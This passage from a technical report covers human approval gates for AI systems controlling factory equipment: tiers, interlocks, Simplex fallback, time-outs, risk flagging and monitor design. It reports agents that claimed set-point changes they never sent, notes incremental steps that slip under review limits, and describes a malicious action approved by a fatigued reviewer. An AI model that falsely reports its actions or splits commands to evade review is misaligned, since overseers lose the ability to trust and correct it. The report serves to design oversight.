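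| Raise the barrel to 240 °C | 3 | Outside the tested range |
| Restart after an unplanned stop | 3 | A part may be stuck in the mould, so someone has to look |
| Load the recipe for a different mould | 4, two people | Changes many settings at once, and a mismatch could wreck an expensive mould |
| Change the program that times the ejector | 4, planned change | Affects every later cycle, including rare faults |
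| Widen an approved range | Closed | The AI system would be setting its own authority |
| Switch off the guard-door interlock | Closed | A person could be crushed, and no production gain justifies that risk |

Requiring two people to approve tier 4 commands catches more mistakes only if they check separately. If each catches 70% of mistakes and their errors are independent, they both miss 9% of mistakes. If the second person signs just because the first has, 30% are still missed. For the mould change, one person could read the number stamped on the mould while the other checks the recipe.

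Microsoft follows a stricter rule in its cloud network. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that can read data from production equipment but cannot change it directly. To make a change, an agent has to call a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written and tested. If a change needs approval from several people, the agent cannot submit the request. The company reports no unauthorised changes in eight months and says the system wrongly blocked only 0.3% of legitimate operations. Unauthorised changes are those that break the access rules, so their absence is not evidence that the permitted changes were right.

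A moulding plant could copy the playbook idea by letting the AI system choose among five tested recipes instead of composing its own settings. That would rule out untested combinations, although the system could still choose the wrong recipe.

### Small steps that add up

The tiers above have a loophole. A 30-bar rise in holding pressure has to wait for a minute, but three 10-bar rises in a row would each run immediately. The AI system could do this without intending to evade review, for example by making a small correction, detecting too little effect and making another.

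An hourly limit on total change closes the loophole. If tier 1 allows 10 bar an hour, the second step goes to tier 2. Engineers should also measure the allowed range from the approved standard setting, not the present one. If a rule allowed any change of up to 2 °C from the present value, the barrel could climb from 230 to 240 °C in five steps without the approval that a single 10 °C change would need.

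Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested such limits on a working air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. Language-model agents tried to bring humidity or temperature into a target band by changing a set-point. Each command had to pass a fixed layer of software that checked whether the agent was allowed to change that set-point, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. The software then limited the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and enforced a waiting time between changes.

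In 14 runs, the software refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for a set-point the agent was not allowed to change, one exceeded the step limit, and nine exceeded the limit on total change. Those nine had values within the permitted range, so a range check alone would have let them through. The share of refusals is probably higher than in normal use, because the researchers did not tell the agents the limits in advance.

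The agents still reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs, so the limits left them enough authority to be useful. But the limit on total change allowed the room to warm by only about 0.5 °C, compared with about 1 °C under the full permitted range. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting more change after it had reached the limit.

Limits on single settings do not stop several of them from moving towards an extreme together. One simple remedy is to add up the share of each allowance that the AI system has used:

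|change in temperature| / 6 + |change in pressure| / 40 + |change in cooling time| / 2 ≤ 1.5

At 234 °C and 530 bar, the first two terms are 0.67 and 0.75, which add up to 1.42. Shortening the cooling time by one second would add 0.5 and bring the total to 1.92, which is above the limit of 1.5, so that command would need approval. The limit is a rough choice, and trials at the extreme combinations are better evidence of what the machine can tolerate.

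Software outside the AI system has to apply these rules, since an AI system that misjudges a command may also misjudge whether the command is allowed. NAMUR, a process industry users' association, has published recommendation NE 178 on systems that verify requests from outside applications before the requests reach the core controls. The recommendation covers how to administer and operate these systems, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*.

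*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that builds mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick. An AI agent wrote the recipes, and the machine's control software checked permissions at every command. The three permission levels covered reading data, running recipes and operating devices manually. However, some rules, including the requirement that a person authorise a new pair of materials, existed only as written instructions, which fail if the operator forgets them.

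### Commands that are both dangerous and urgent

Some commands could cause serious harm if they are wrong or late, and must take effect before anyone can respond. Human approval cannot protect against either error in these cases. If the urgent action always moves the plant to a safer state, such as cutting the power to a closing mould, automatic equipment should take it without approval.

The harder case is an action that is itself dangerous. Venting an overpressurised reactor may prevent an explosion but release toxic gas. Engineers can sometimes gain time for a decision, for example by detecting the pressure rise earlier or keeping less material in the reactor. If they can't, a device with a fixed threshold should trigger the action, because engineers can analyse and test its behaviour in advance. The AI system should have no authority over the device.

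An interlock is the simplest such device. When someone opens the guard door of the moulding machine, a switch cuts the power that closes the mould. An interlock covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and it works only if its sensor and switch work. It also doesn't stop a wrong command that stays below its threshold, so a cut-out set at 260 °C would let a bad recipe run at 240 °C.

A separate safety controller handles conditions that involve several signals. It might allow the mould to close only if the guard is shut, the robot arm is outside and no part remains inside. Such controllers usually run the same logic on two processors and stop the machine if the results differ. This catches a failed processor but not a mistake in the logic, because both processors would make the same error. If the safety controller shares a sensor with the AI system, a fault in that sensor can give both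 of them wrong data.

Range and rate limits reject a command that sets a value outside a permitted range or changes it too fast. They stop absurd values with little effort, and engineers can apply them inside the PLC. But a wrong value within the limits goes through, and a strict rate limit can also delay a large correction that the process needs. When Penkov and colleagues made mirrors using the calibration data that the agent first received, the commands were within valid limits, but the layer spacing was 20% off target, compared with a permitted 3%. After two rounds of measurement and correction, the error was 0.79%. The safety software could not catch the first error because it contained no model of how the layers form.

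### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets an unproven controller run a process while a simpler, proven one stands by. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for high-assurance process control. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list its three parts. A high-performance controller, here the AI system, normally runs the process. A safe controller can recover the process or halt it. A monitor watches the state of the process and switches to the safe controller when necessary.

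The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such states recoverable. A state can be within the safety limits and still be unrecoverable, for instance when a machine is moving too fast to stop in time. A common way to set the switching point is to step back from the edge of the recoverable states by the furthest the process could move between two checks:

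switching point = edge of recoverable states − fastest rate of change × time between checks

Suppose the plastic in the barrel starts to decompose at 260 °C, and heat stored in the heaters can raise the temperature by another 10 °C after they switch off. The recoverable states then end at 250 °C. If the barrel heats by at most 0.3 °C a second and the monitor checks every ten seconds, the monitor has to switch at 250 − 0.3 × 10, or 247 °C.

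If a supervisor had to approve the switch and took up to a minute, the switching point would be 250 − 0.3 × 60, or 232 °C. The barrel often reaches that temperature in normal production, so the supervisor would get frequent requests to stop a healthy machine.

The safe controller doesn't have to match the AI system's performance. It might only switch off the heaters or return the machine to its standard recipe. It can also protect against unsafe commands from people. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aviation version in which the controller under supervision may be a human pilot, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. In a factory, the monitor should likewise treat supervisor-approved commands the same as unreviewed ones.

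Engineers also have to decide when the AI system gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Nesti and colleagues allow the monitor to switch back, but warn that alternating between two controllers can make a process unstable. For the barrel, a cautious rule would require ten minutes below 236 °C and then a tier 3 approval.

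Simplex protects only against the conditions the monitor measures. A batch of warped parts would not trigger the switch to the safe controller, and a sensor that reads 20 °C too low would delay it until the plastic had begun to decompose. If a heater relay sticks in the "on" position, the safe controller cannot turn the heater off, so the machine still needs an interlock that cuts the power by a separate route.

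The method also works only if the safe controller is actually safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, relax the need to prove this in advance by checking the controllers' outputs while the system runs. They ran their tests on groups of robots and aircraft, while Nesti and colleagues used a pendulum and a small rover. The principle transfers well to a barrel heater, which is slow and has one main variable, but less easily to a chemical reactor, where nobody may know exactly which states are recoverable.

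### When nobody answers

Every request needs a time-out rule, which states what happens if the supervisor does not respond. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents in companies, lets the organisation configure whether an unanswered request leads to termination or a hold. Either is usually acceptable for a bank payment, but cancelling a machine command leaves the problem that prompted it unresolved, so a plant needs more options.

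| Response to silence | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | A slow process in a steady state | Conditions drift until the old value is wrong |
| Return to conventional control | A process with a working rule-based controller | The output jumps unless the controller starts from the present value |
| Stop safely | Equipment that is dangerous to run and harmless to stop | Material hardens or decomposes, and the restart adds risk |
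| Escalate to another person | A process with time for a second review | The second person may not answer either |

Doing nothing can cause damage even when the machine is stopped. Suppose the moulding machine has stopped, and a restart request is waiting for a supervisor who is in a meeting. The barrel stays at 230 °C and holds enough plastic for ten parts, so in normal production the plastic is heated for ten cycles, or five minutes. If the plastic starts to degrade after 15 minutes, the oldest of it will start degrading ten minutes after the stop. Holding the last value would ruin the material, and some plastics give off corrosive gas as they decompose.

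A better rule would alert a second supervisor after three minutes and start cooling the barrel to a standby temperature after seven, which leaves three minutes for the temperature to fall. Cooling the barrel is a control command, so the engineers have to approve it in advance as part of the rule. The timer should run in the PLC, because the server that sends the requests may have failed.

Vyas and Mercangöz include a similar fallback in the general design of their language-model controller. If the model finds no valid command within its permitted number of attempts, a conservative automatic policy or a human operator takes control. The automatic policy is safer at night, when no operator is present, because handing over control would in effect hold the last value.

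Tier 2 needs special care because a lack of response counts as approval. If nobody has touched the screen for 20 minutes, the software can prompt the supervisor to confirm they are present, and treat tier 2 commands as tier 3 until the supervisor confirms.

A safe stop also takes time. On the machine used by Penkov and colleagues, an abort took about 30 seconds, and an open message box could stall the shutdown until a person closed it. The time-out rule therefore has to start early enough for the stop to finish. If the connection failed after a command was sent, the agent could not tell from the response whether the machine had carried it out, so software should read the machine's actual state before resending any command.

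### Tiers that go stale or slip

The approved ranges hold only for the conditions of the trials. If the line switches to a plastic that decomposes at 220 °C, a tier 1 command to heat the barrel to 232 °C becomes dangerous. It is safest to store a separate set of tiers for each combination of product, mould and material. When the software finds no matching set, all commands in tiers 1 and 2 move to tier 3. The software can check the mould automatically if the mould has an electronic tag, but may have to rely on someone to enter the material correctly.

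Other changes are more gradual, such as a mould wearing, a heater ageing or a supplier slightly altering the plastic. If each approved range expires, perhaps after six months, engineers have to repeat at least part of the trial.

People will also want to move commands to lower tiers, because production managers lose output while requests wait and supervisors get tired of answering them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could do this automatically by learning the thresholds from users, so that actions a user always approves no longer need approval.

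On a production line, that would give a class of commands permanent permission to run based on careless approvals. If 1% of commands are wrong and a supervisor catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, without rejecting anything else, the supervisor will approve 99.86% of commands, and the class will look almost perfectly safe in the log.

Moving a command to a lower tier changes the control arrangements for every later shift, so it should be a tier 4 change. The engineer responsible for safety should be one of the two people who sign, because a production manager has an interest in the result. After an accident, managers may instead move everything to tier 3. That can overload the supervisor, so each addition to tier 3 should come with an estimate of how many requests an hour it will cause.

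### How a command earns a lower tier

A command class can start in trial operation, where the AI system records the commands it would have issued and engineers compare them with what the operators did. The class then moves to tier 3, where the commands run and plant staff can see the results. If the results are good, the class moves to tier 2 and later to tier 1, at first within a narrow range.

Each class of command needs its own approval record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a combined approval rate can stay steady while the rates for two kinds of action move in opposite directions. Suppose supervisors approve 90 of 100 temperature changes and 90 of 100 pressure changes in one month, then 100 and 80 in the next. The combined rate is 90% both times, but only the temperature record supports loosening the approval requirement. The record should also show when a supervisor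 altered a value before approving it, because those approvals are not evidence that human review can be removed.

The plant might require 300 good results in a row for the temperature changes. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Yokkaichi trial, this would put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the commands covered varied conditions and someone measured the parts. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for a change that could spoil three parts but far too high for one that could wreck a mould. Some commands should therefore stay in a high tier whatever their record, and the law may require this for others.

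The record used to decide a promotion has to come from the machine, because the agent's own account can include commands it never sent. In at least four of the 14 runs by Joo and Kim, the agents reported set-point changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours while describing five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant.

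A record also applies only to the version of the AI system that produced it. Penkov and colleagues switched to a different language model after the first run on the real machine and changed the agent's instructions seven times during the project. Such changes are normal in research, but in a factory each one would call for at least a shorter repeat of the trial. The plant should automatically return a class to tier 3 after a serious error, an unexplained interlock trip or the replacement of a sensor that the AI system relies on, because the people on shift may be reluctant to give up a system that saves them work.

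## How can a system flag only the commands that need a person?

Approval tiers sort commands by class, but a usually harmless class occasionally contains a bad command. On the moulding line, a 2 °C rise in barrel temperature runs without review every day, even the day after a fitter has replaced a heater, when it may be riskier. Context-based flagging adds a run-time check in which software scores each command's risk from the current state of the plant, and the supervisor sees the command only if its score is above a threshold. The written tiers still apply, however low the score. The main experiments used fraud cases, photographs and simulated reviewers, so their percentages do not apply to factories.

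### Six warning signals

The most obvious signal is the AI system's own uncertainty. Engineers can train several models on different samples of the plant's data and compare their answers. If five models recommend between 185 and 187 °C for the paint oven, the command can run, but if the answers range from 178 to 193 °C, a person should review it. With a language model, software can ask the same question several times and count how often the answer changes. This signal fails when all the models have learned the same mistake.

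A plant can also check whether the model's stated probabilities are accurate, for instance whether commands rated 90% likely to be right turn out right nine times in ten. But accurate probabilities don't guarantee that the model can tell right commands from wrong ones. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a fraud classifier whose probabilities were off by only about 1 to 5 percentage points on average. Given one fraudulent and one legitimate case, this classifier would score the fraudulent one higher only 70% to 76% of the time.

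Another signal is an input unlike the training data. A simple measure counts how many standard deviations each reading lies from its training average and combines the results:

distance = √(sum of ((reading − average) / standard deviation)²)

Suppose humidity in the training data averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and line speed averaged 2 metres a minute with a standard deviation of 0.1. A humidity of 65% at 2.2 metres a minute is then 3 standard deviations from the average humidity and 2 from the average speed, which gives a distance of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6. A refined version, the Mahalanobis distance, also detects unusual combinations of ordinary readings. Both versions miss a broken sensor that reads 50% on a wet day and may flag nearly every command in the first hot week of summer.

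Software can also test the command on a digital twin, a simulation updated with readings from the plant. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), language-model agents propose corrections for a fault, and each correction reaches the plant only after it has passed a safety check in simulation. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a more detailed check, in which the simulation starts from the fault and current conditions, follows the timing of each action, and predicts how the process will behave and which limits it would break. A separate agent then accepts the plan or sends it back for revision. An approval gate could instead send the command to the supervisor whenever the twin's forecast differs from the AI system's by more than twice the twin's usual error.

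A digital twin gives false reassurance if it reads the same faulty sensor as the AI model or doesn't account for a worn burner. Letting a language model retry, as in the design by Vyas and Mercangöz, adds the risk that it will arrive at a command that passes only because of an error in the twin.

Closeness to a limit is easier to calculate:

margin = (limit − proposed value) / normal variation

If the oven's limit is 195 °C and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a request for 194 °C has a margin of one standard deviation, and the temperature would exceed the limit about 16% of the time. Flagging commands with small margins misses wrong values in the middle of the range. It also produces many needless flags if the most efficient settings lie near a limit, as they often do.

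Sensor faults and recent maintenance call for simple rules. The software might flag every oven command for 24 hours after burner work, whenever two humidity sensors differ by more than five points, or whenever one reading has not changed for ten minutes. These rules fail if nobody logs the work or if both sensors drift in the same direction. On a large site where repairs are constant, the 24-hour rule could flag almost every command.

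The last signal is an unusual sequence of commands. Software can count how often one type of command followed another in past logs. If only 2% of temperature increases were followed immediately by another, the probability of two more after the first is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. Checking for rare sequences can reveal small steps that add up, or a controller that keeps reacting to its own errors. However, start-ups and product changes also produce rare sequences, and the check would miss a harmful sequence made of common steps. Turan treats such checks as existing work and tests only single actions.

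### Confident mistakes and combined scores

The faulty humidity sensor in the earlier example leads the AI system to request 192 °C instead of 186 °C. If the false reading is plausible, all five models agree because they all received it. The input resembles the training data, the twin uses the same sensor, the request is three standard deviations below the limit, and a single rise is an ordinary command. Only the comparison with a second humidity sensor reveals the problem. Engineers should therefore favour signals that rely on evidence the AI model did not use.

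Using all six signals also increases false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 1% of good commands and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶).

In *Pre-arrival OCC decision support for aircraft turnaround coordination*, Purohit, Feuerle and Hecker (2026) combined several signals to score the readiness of aircraft that were about to land. The score starts at 100, and each problem subtracts points. Critical maintenance subtracts 30 points, which a good catering status cannot restore. A factory's risk score can follow the same rule as its approval tiers, where the most serious criterion determines the tier.

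The rules placed 654 of 1,000 synthetic cases in the top two of four alert levels. Purohit and colleagues made most of the cases difficult on purpose, so this share does not predict how many real cases would rank that high. But if a control centre did get that many high-level alerts, the levels would give it little help in choosing what to handle first. In two of eight tests, the readiness score also rose by up to half a point when malfunctions became more numerous or severe. Engineers can run the same kind of test on a risk score by worsening one input at a time and checking that the score never falls.

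### Why most flags are false

Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 commands in an eight-hour shift, and 2 of them are harmful. A flagger that catches 90% of harmful commands flags 1.8 of them per shift on average. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 998, that adds about 50. The supervisor then gets about 52 approval requests per shift, and under 4% of them are for harmful commands.

| Good commands wrongly flagged | Requests a shift | Average time between requests | Share truly harmful |
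|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 41 min | 15% |
| 5% | 52 | 9 min | 3.5% |
| 10% | 102 | 5 min | 1.8% |

Most flags are false because there are 499 good commands for every harmful one. In the middle row, catching all the harmful commands instead of 90% would raise the share of flagged commands that are harmful to only 3.9%, while wrongly flagging 1% of good commands instead of 5% would raise it to 15%. At the 5% rate, the flagger alone exceeds the alarm target of one every ten minutes.

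The fraud data used by Alves and colleagues follow the same pattern, with a higher base rate of 1.1% fraudulent applications. When their alert model wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate applications, about 11% of its alerts were real fraud. When it wrongly flagged 15%, that share fell below 6%.

A supervisor reviewing commands from the 5% flagger would see about 28 good commands for each harmful one, and people tend to miss rare targets. If the flagger caught 90% of harmful commands and the supervisor caught 70% of those, together they would stop 63% of all harmful commands.

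### Setting the threshold from a request budget

A plant can base its risk threshold on the number of requests its supervisor can review properly. Suppose the supervisor can review six an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour shift with 1,000 commands. Engineers calculate the risk score for every command in the past few months of logs and set the threshold so that the top 4.8% of scores are above it.

The table estimates how many harmful commands a flagger would miss at different budgets. It assumes that the scores of good and harmful commands each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are as far apart as for the flagger above, which caught 90% of harmful commands and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones. In signal detection theory, this separation is a d′ of 2.93.

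| Budget | Harmful commands flagged | Harmful commands never shown to anyone, per 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 an hour | 67% | 65 of 200 |
| 3 an hour | 82% | 36 of 200 |
| 6 an hour | 89% | 21 of 200 |
| 12 an hour | 95% | 11 of 200 |

Each doubling of the budget gains less than the one before. Going from 6 to 12 requests an hour sends the supervisor ten more harmful commands every 100 shifts but requires 4,800 more reviews. If the supervisor caught 60% of harmful requests at the lower rate, they would catch fewer in total at the higher rate if that percentage fell below about 57%.

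The score should also account for the possible loss. A command with a 1% chance of wrecking a €50,000 mould has an expected loss of €500, while one with a 20% chance of scrapping €100 worth of parts has an expected loss of €20. A plant that ranked commands by probability alone would send the supervisor the second command, even though the first has the higher expected loss.

Requests can still come in bursts under an average budget. The software could raise the threshold after sending the hour's six requests, but a harmful command in the last ten minutes would then be more likely to run without review. A threshold that is too low is also dangerous. Turan simulated this by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who gradually tired, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard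 sent 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh and caught the malicious action until there were about 100 routine ones. A faulty AI system that repeats harmless requests could cause the same failure without an attacker.

People may also disagree about which commands are harmful, and the threshold depends on their labels. Turan had a language model label the same 125 coding actions in three roles. It labeled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Engineers who score past factory commands should have at least two people label a sample separately before trusting the percentages.

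Measuring how many harmful commands the system misses on a live line is harder than setting the threshold. Conklin and colleagues propose regularly sending people some cases that the software would otherwise handle alone. If the system flags six commands an hour, about 950 a shift go unflagged, and on average 0.2 of those are harmful. Checking ten of them at random each shift would find a harmful one about once in 450 shifts, so product tests and planted errors give an answer sooner.

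### Learning to defer

A threshold on uncertainty ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer is a method in which engineers train software to choose between acting and asking, using examples of both the model's and people's decisions. In its basic form, it asks a person when:

chance that the model is right < chance that the person is right

If the model's confidence in an oven command is 80% and supervisors are right 70% of the time in such cases, the software should carry out the command, even though 80% is low. If supervisors are right 95% of the time because they can see the panels, it should ask one of them first. The basic rule assumes that people never tire and have time for every case.

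Zhang and colleagues dropped the first assumption in a method called FALCON, which takes into account the current case and how many the person has already reviewed. During training, the software earns a reward for each correct final answer and a penalty if it sends the person more or fewer cases than the budget sets. It can therefore learn to save the person's attention for later cases.

They tested it on four sets of images with simulated experts. On photographs of everyday objects, for example, an expert's accuracy started at 70% to 90%, rose at first and eventually fell to between 40% and 50%. The table gives accuracy averaged over every way of dividing the work, from all human to all AI.

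| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Colon tissue | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Emotions in photographs | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| Collagen fibres under a microscope | 84.6% | 86.1% |

The advantage was larger when people tired quickly. For everyday objects, FALCON led by 4.2 percentage points when the expert's accuracy dropped from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps, and by 2.4 points when the expert stayed above 80% throughout. It also did best with a fatigue curve based on real radiologists, whose detection rate had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the errors were still simulated, and the simulation made every case equally tiring and equally likely to be misjudged, whereas a real supervisor finds some commands much harder than others.

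Alves and colleagues addressed limited capacity with a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates whether a case is fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then divides a batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. The limits can change from day to day without retraining.

The test used a million synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts reviewing the alerts. In the main setting, a missed fraud counted about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. With the lower alert rate, the weighted errors per 100 alerts were equivalent to 4.6 missed frauds when the classifier decided alone, 4.0 when the software assigned cases at random, 3.6 with an earlier learning-to-defer method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of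 8.4% in weighted errors across all settings. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment.

A bank can collect a day's applications before dividing them up, but an oven command can't wait for the rest of the shift's commands. A factory would also struggle to get the training data. Alves and colleagues used about 2,900 decisions per analyst, each with a known right answer. A supervisor who handles 52 requests a shift would make that many decisions in 56 shifts, but only about 100 of them would concern harmful commands, and the right answer for many of the rejected commands would remain unknown. A threshold with a request budget is a more realistic start for most plants.

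### Flagging that adapts to the supervisor

Software could also change the threshold according to how busy the supervisor is. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of a similar idea with 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse. The students wore EEG caps, which recorded their brain activity, while they handled simulated traffic. Software compared the signals with those from each student's earlier easy and hard sessions to calculate a workload index, averaged over 30 seconds. When the index passed a student's personal threshold, the screen showed only critical alarms, hid irrelevant aircraft and made radio calls and collision warnings easier to spot.

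Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with these changes available and one without. Students used the interface faster when the changes were available (p = 0.045), and their brain signals indicated a lower workload in the hard part (p = 0.04). Their own ratings of workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.068).

This is modest support for filtering requests. The screen made four changes at once, so the benefit may not have come from hiding alarms. In the calibration data, the software correctly distinguished easy periods from hard ones only 75% of the time on average. Aricò and colleagues measured how quickly the students acted, but not whether they missed something important that the software had hidden.

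An employer using the cap would be recording signals from a worker's brain, which raises a privacy objection. The students were volunteers, and the researchers released only group results. A supervisor whose job depends on wearing the cap cannot refuse as freely, and a manager might use a record of the supervisor's slow or tired hours in a pay review. Deleting the raw signals and keeping the index from managers would reduce the problem, but the worker would still have to trust the company to do both.

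Conklin and colleagues also object that body sensors are invasive and fragile, and propose estimating workload from equipment data instead. On a submarine, their software would assume a high workload if the boat had manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour or was tracking more than 15 nearby vessels. A factory could count active alarms, product changes and lines in start-up. Such data is less intrusive, but in a control room with one operator it still describes an identifiable person. Conklin and colleagues present its link to the quality of people's reviews as an untested hypothesis.

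Sending a busy supervisor fewer requests is risky because supervisors are busiest during upsets, when commands are more likely to be wrong. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate danger separately from workload and hold back only low-value alerts. A factory can also restrict the AI system when the supervisor is overloaded. For example, the software could cut the permitted temperature step at the oven from 2 °C to 1 °C and hold everything else at its present value, provided the process can safely wait.

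### A second model as first reviewer

A second AI model can check every command before it reaches the plant, within seconds and without fatigue, and pass only the suspicious ones to the supervisor. For example, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the coding experiment. An earlier version wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary commands and missed 17% of real oversteps. At those rates, the shift of 1,000 commands would produce about six requests, almost 30% of them for harmful commands. Error rates in a factory would probably be higher, because a wrong set-point is probably harder to recognise than a command that deletes files.

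A second model helps least when it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and those with the same developer or underlying design. The two most accurate models on the market may therefore have similar weaknesses.

Adding more reviewers brings less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

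n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

The same correlation would make a pair of reviewers at a gate less effective. If each missed 11% of harmful commands independently, 1.2% would get past both. With a correlation of 0.21, the share would be 0.11² + 0.21 × 0.11 × 0.89, or 3.3%, nearly three times as many.

A different type of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and decision models grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. Shared training habits are one possible cause, and another is that some criteria were unclear even to the human graders.

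These studies are about judging text, but shared errors could be worse in a plant, where both models may use the same instruments. Suppose 70 of 100 harmful commands are slips, such as a missing minus sign, and the reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 30 come from a faulty sensor that both models use, and the reviewer catches 10% of those. Overall, it catches about 70 of the 100, but a test with only slips would show a 95% detection rate. Connecting the reviewer to the second humidity sensor would probably help more than using a larger model as the reviewer.

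## How should the request and the supervisor's job be designed?

Even a well-tuned flagger sends the supervisor many harmless commands for each harmful one, so the supervisor has to tell them apart, often within seconds. How accurately the supervisor does this depends on what the request shows and on the supervisor's working conditions. Most experiments on requests involve software agents doing office or coding tasks, and most of the advice on working conditions is untested.

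### What a request has to show

Suppose the AI system at the paint oven proposes 186 °C at 10:40. The table shows two ways to present this command, with illustrative numbers.

| Item | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Write 186.0 to TIC-204.SP | Raise the oven from 180 to 186 °C. Line speed stays at 2 m/min |
| Warning from the control software | None | A fitter replaced a burner nozzle at 07:40 |
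| Predicted effect | None | Oven reaches 186 °C in 5 minutes. Soft panels fall from 30% to 2% |
| Reason | "Optimises cure quality", 94% confidence | Humidity is 68%, up from 52% at 08:00. The second sensor reads 66% |
| Nearby limits | None | These panels burn above 190 °C. The usual range is 178 to 187 °C |
| Time left | None | Answer by 10:43 to save the first panels. Expires at 10:50 |
| If refused | None | Oven stays at 180 °C. About 18 panels an hour come out soft |

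The poor request may be accurate, but the supervisor would have to look up the present set-point, the humidity and the paint's limits on other screens. The good request includes line speed because the pilots studied by Olson and Sarter often missed changes that the automation made beyond the one they expected. The last row is easy to forget, but without it, refusing can look like the safe choice even when it spoils panels.

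The four displays that Hossain and colleagues compared on office tasks, with 20 volunteers each, show what extra information does.

| Display | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 57% | 90% | 23 s |
| Exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 s |
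| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 76% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that step runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

The extra information seems to have improved people's judgement. Their d′, which measures how well they tell good commands from bad ones, rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence display. They also approved fewer harmless requests with the fuller displays, so they may have become more suspicious as well. At 40 requests an hour, the longer reviews, with a median of 33 seconds, add up to 22 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the short description. A plant that improves its requests may therefore have to send fewer of them.

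The consequence display did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests, the same number as with the log. At the oven, a supervisor could approve a harmless-looking rise of 2 °C without knowing that it was the fourth that morning. The request should therefore show the total change as well as the latest step.

A general risk label is less useful than the specific rule that applies. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software behind their display. It caught 86% of violations that built up over several steps when it had the user's instructions to compare against, and only 38% when it didn't. False alerts rose from 4% to 13%. By analogy, "panels burn above 190 °C" should help an oven supervisor more than "high-risk temperature change".

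The control software should supply the values, limits and warnings, because an AI system that has misjudged a command may also describe it misleadingly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which tested the programs that carry out AI agents' actions, recommends putting the program's warning above the model's reason, since a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation. It also recommends that stopping the agent cancel all open requests, so that a late click has no effect. Four of the five programs it tested wait indefinitely for an answer, which would be unsuitable for controlling an oven.

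Supervisors also need more than one way to say no. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If the supervisor thinks the humidity sensor is faulty, refusing 186 °C may only lead the software to request 187 °C based on the same reading. A "wrong reason" button could hold every request that relies on that sensor until someone checks the sensor. A "wrong value" button could let the supervisor enter 184 °C on the same screen, and the software would then check it against the limits.

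### When the request hides the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows what can happen when people see a command but not its effect. It collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files on people's computers, mostly during coding. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted or overwritten files, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

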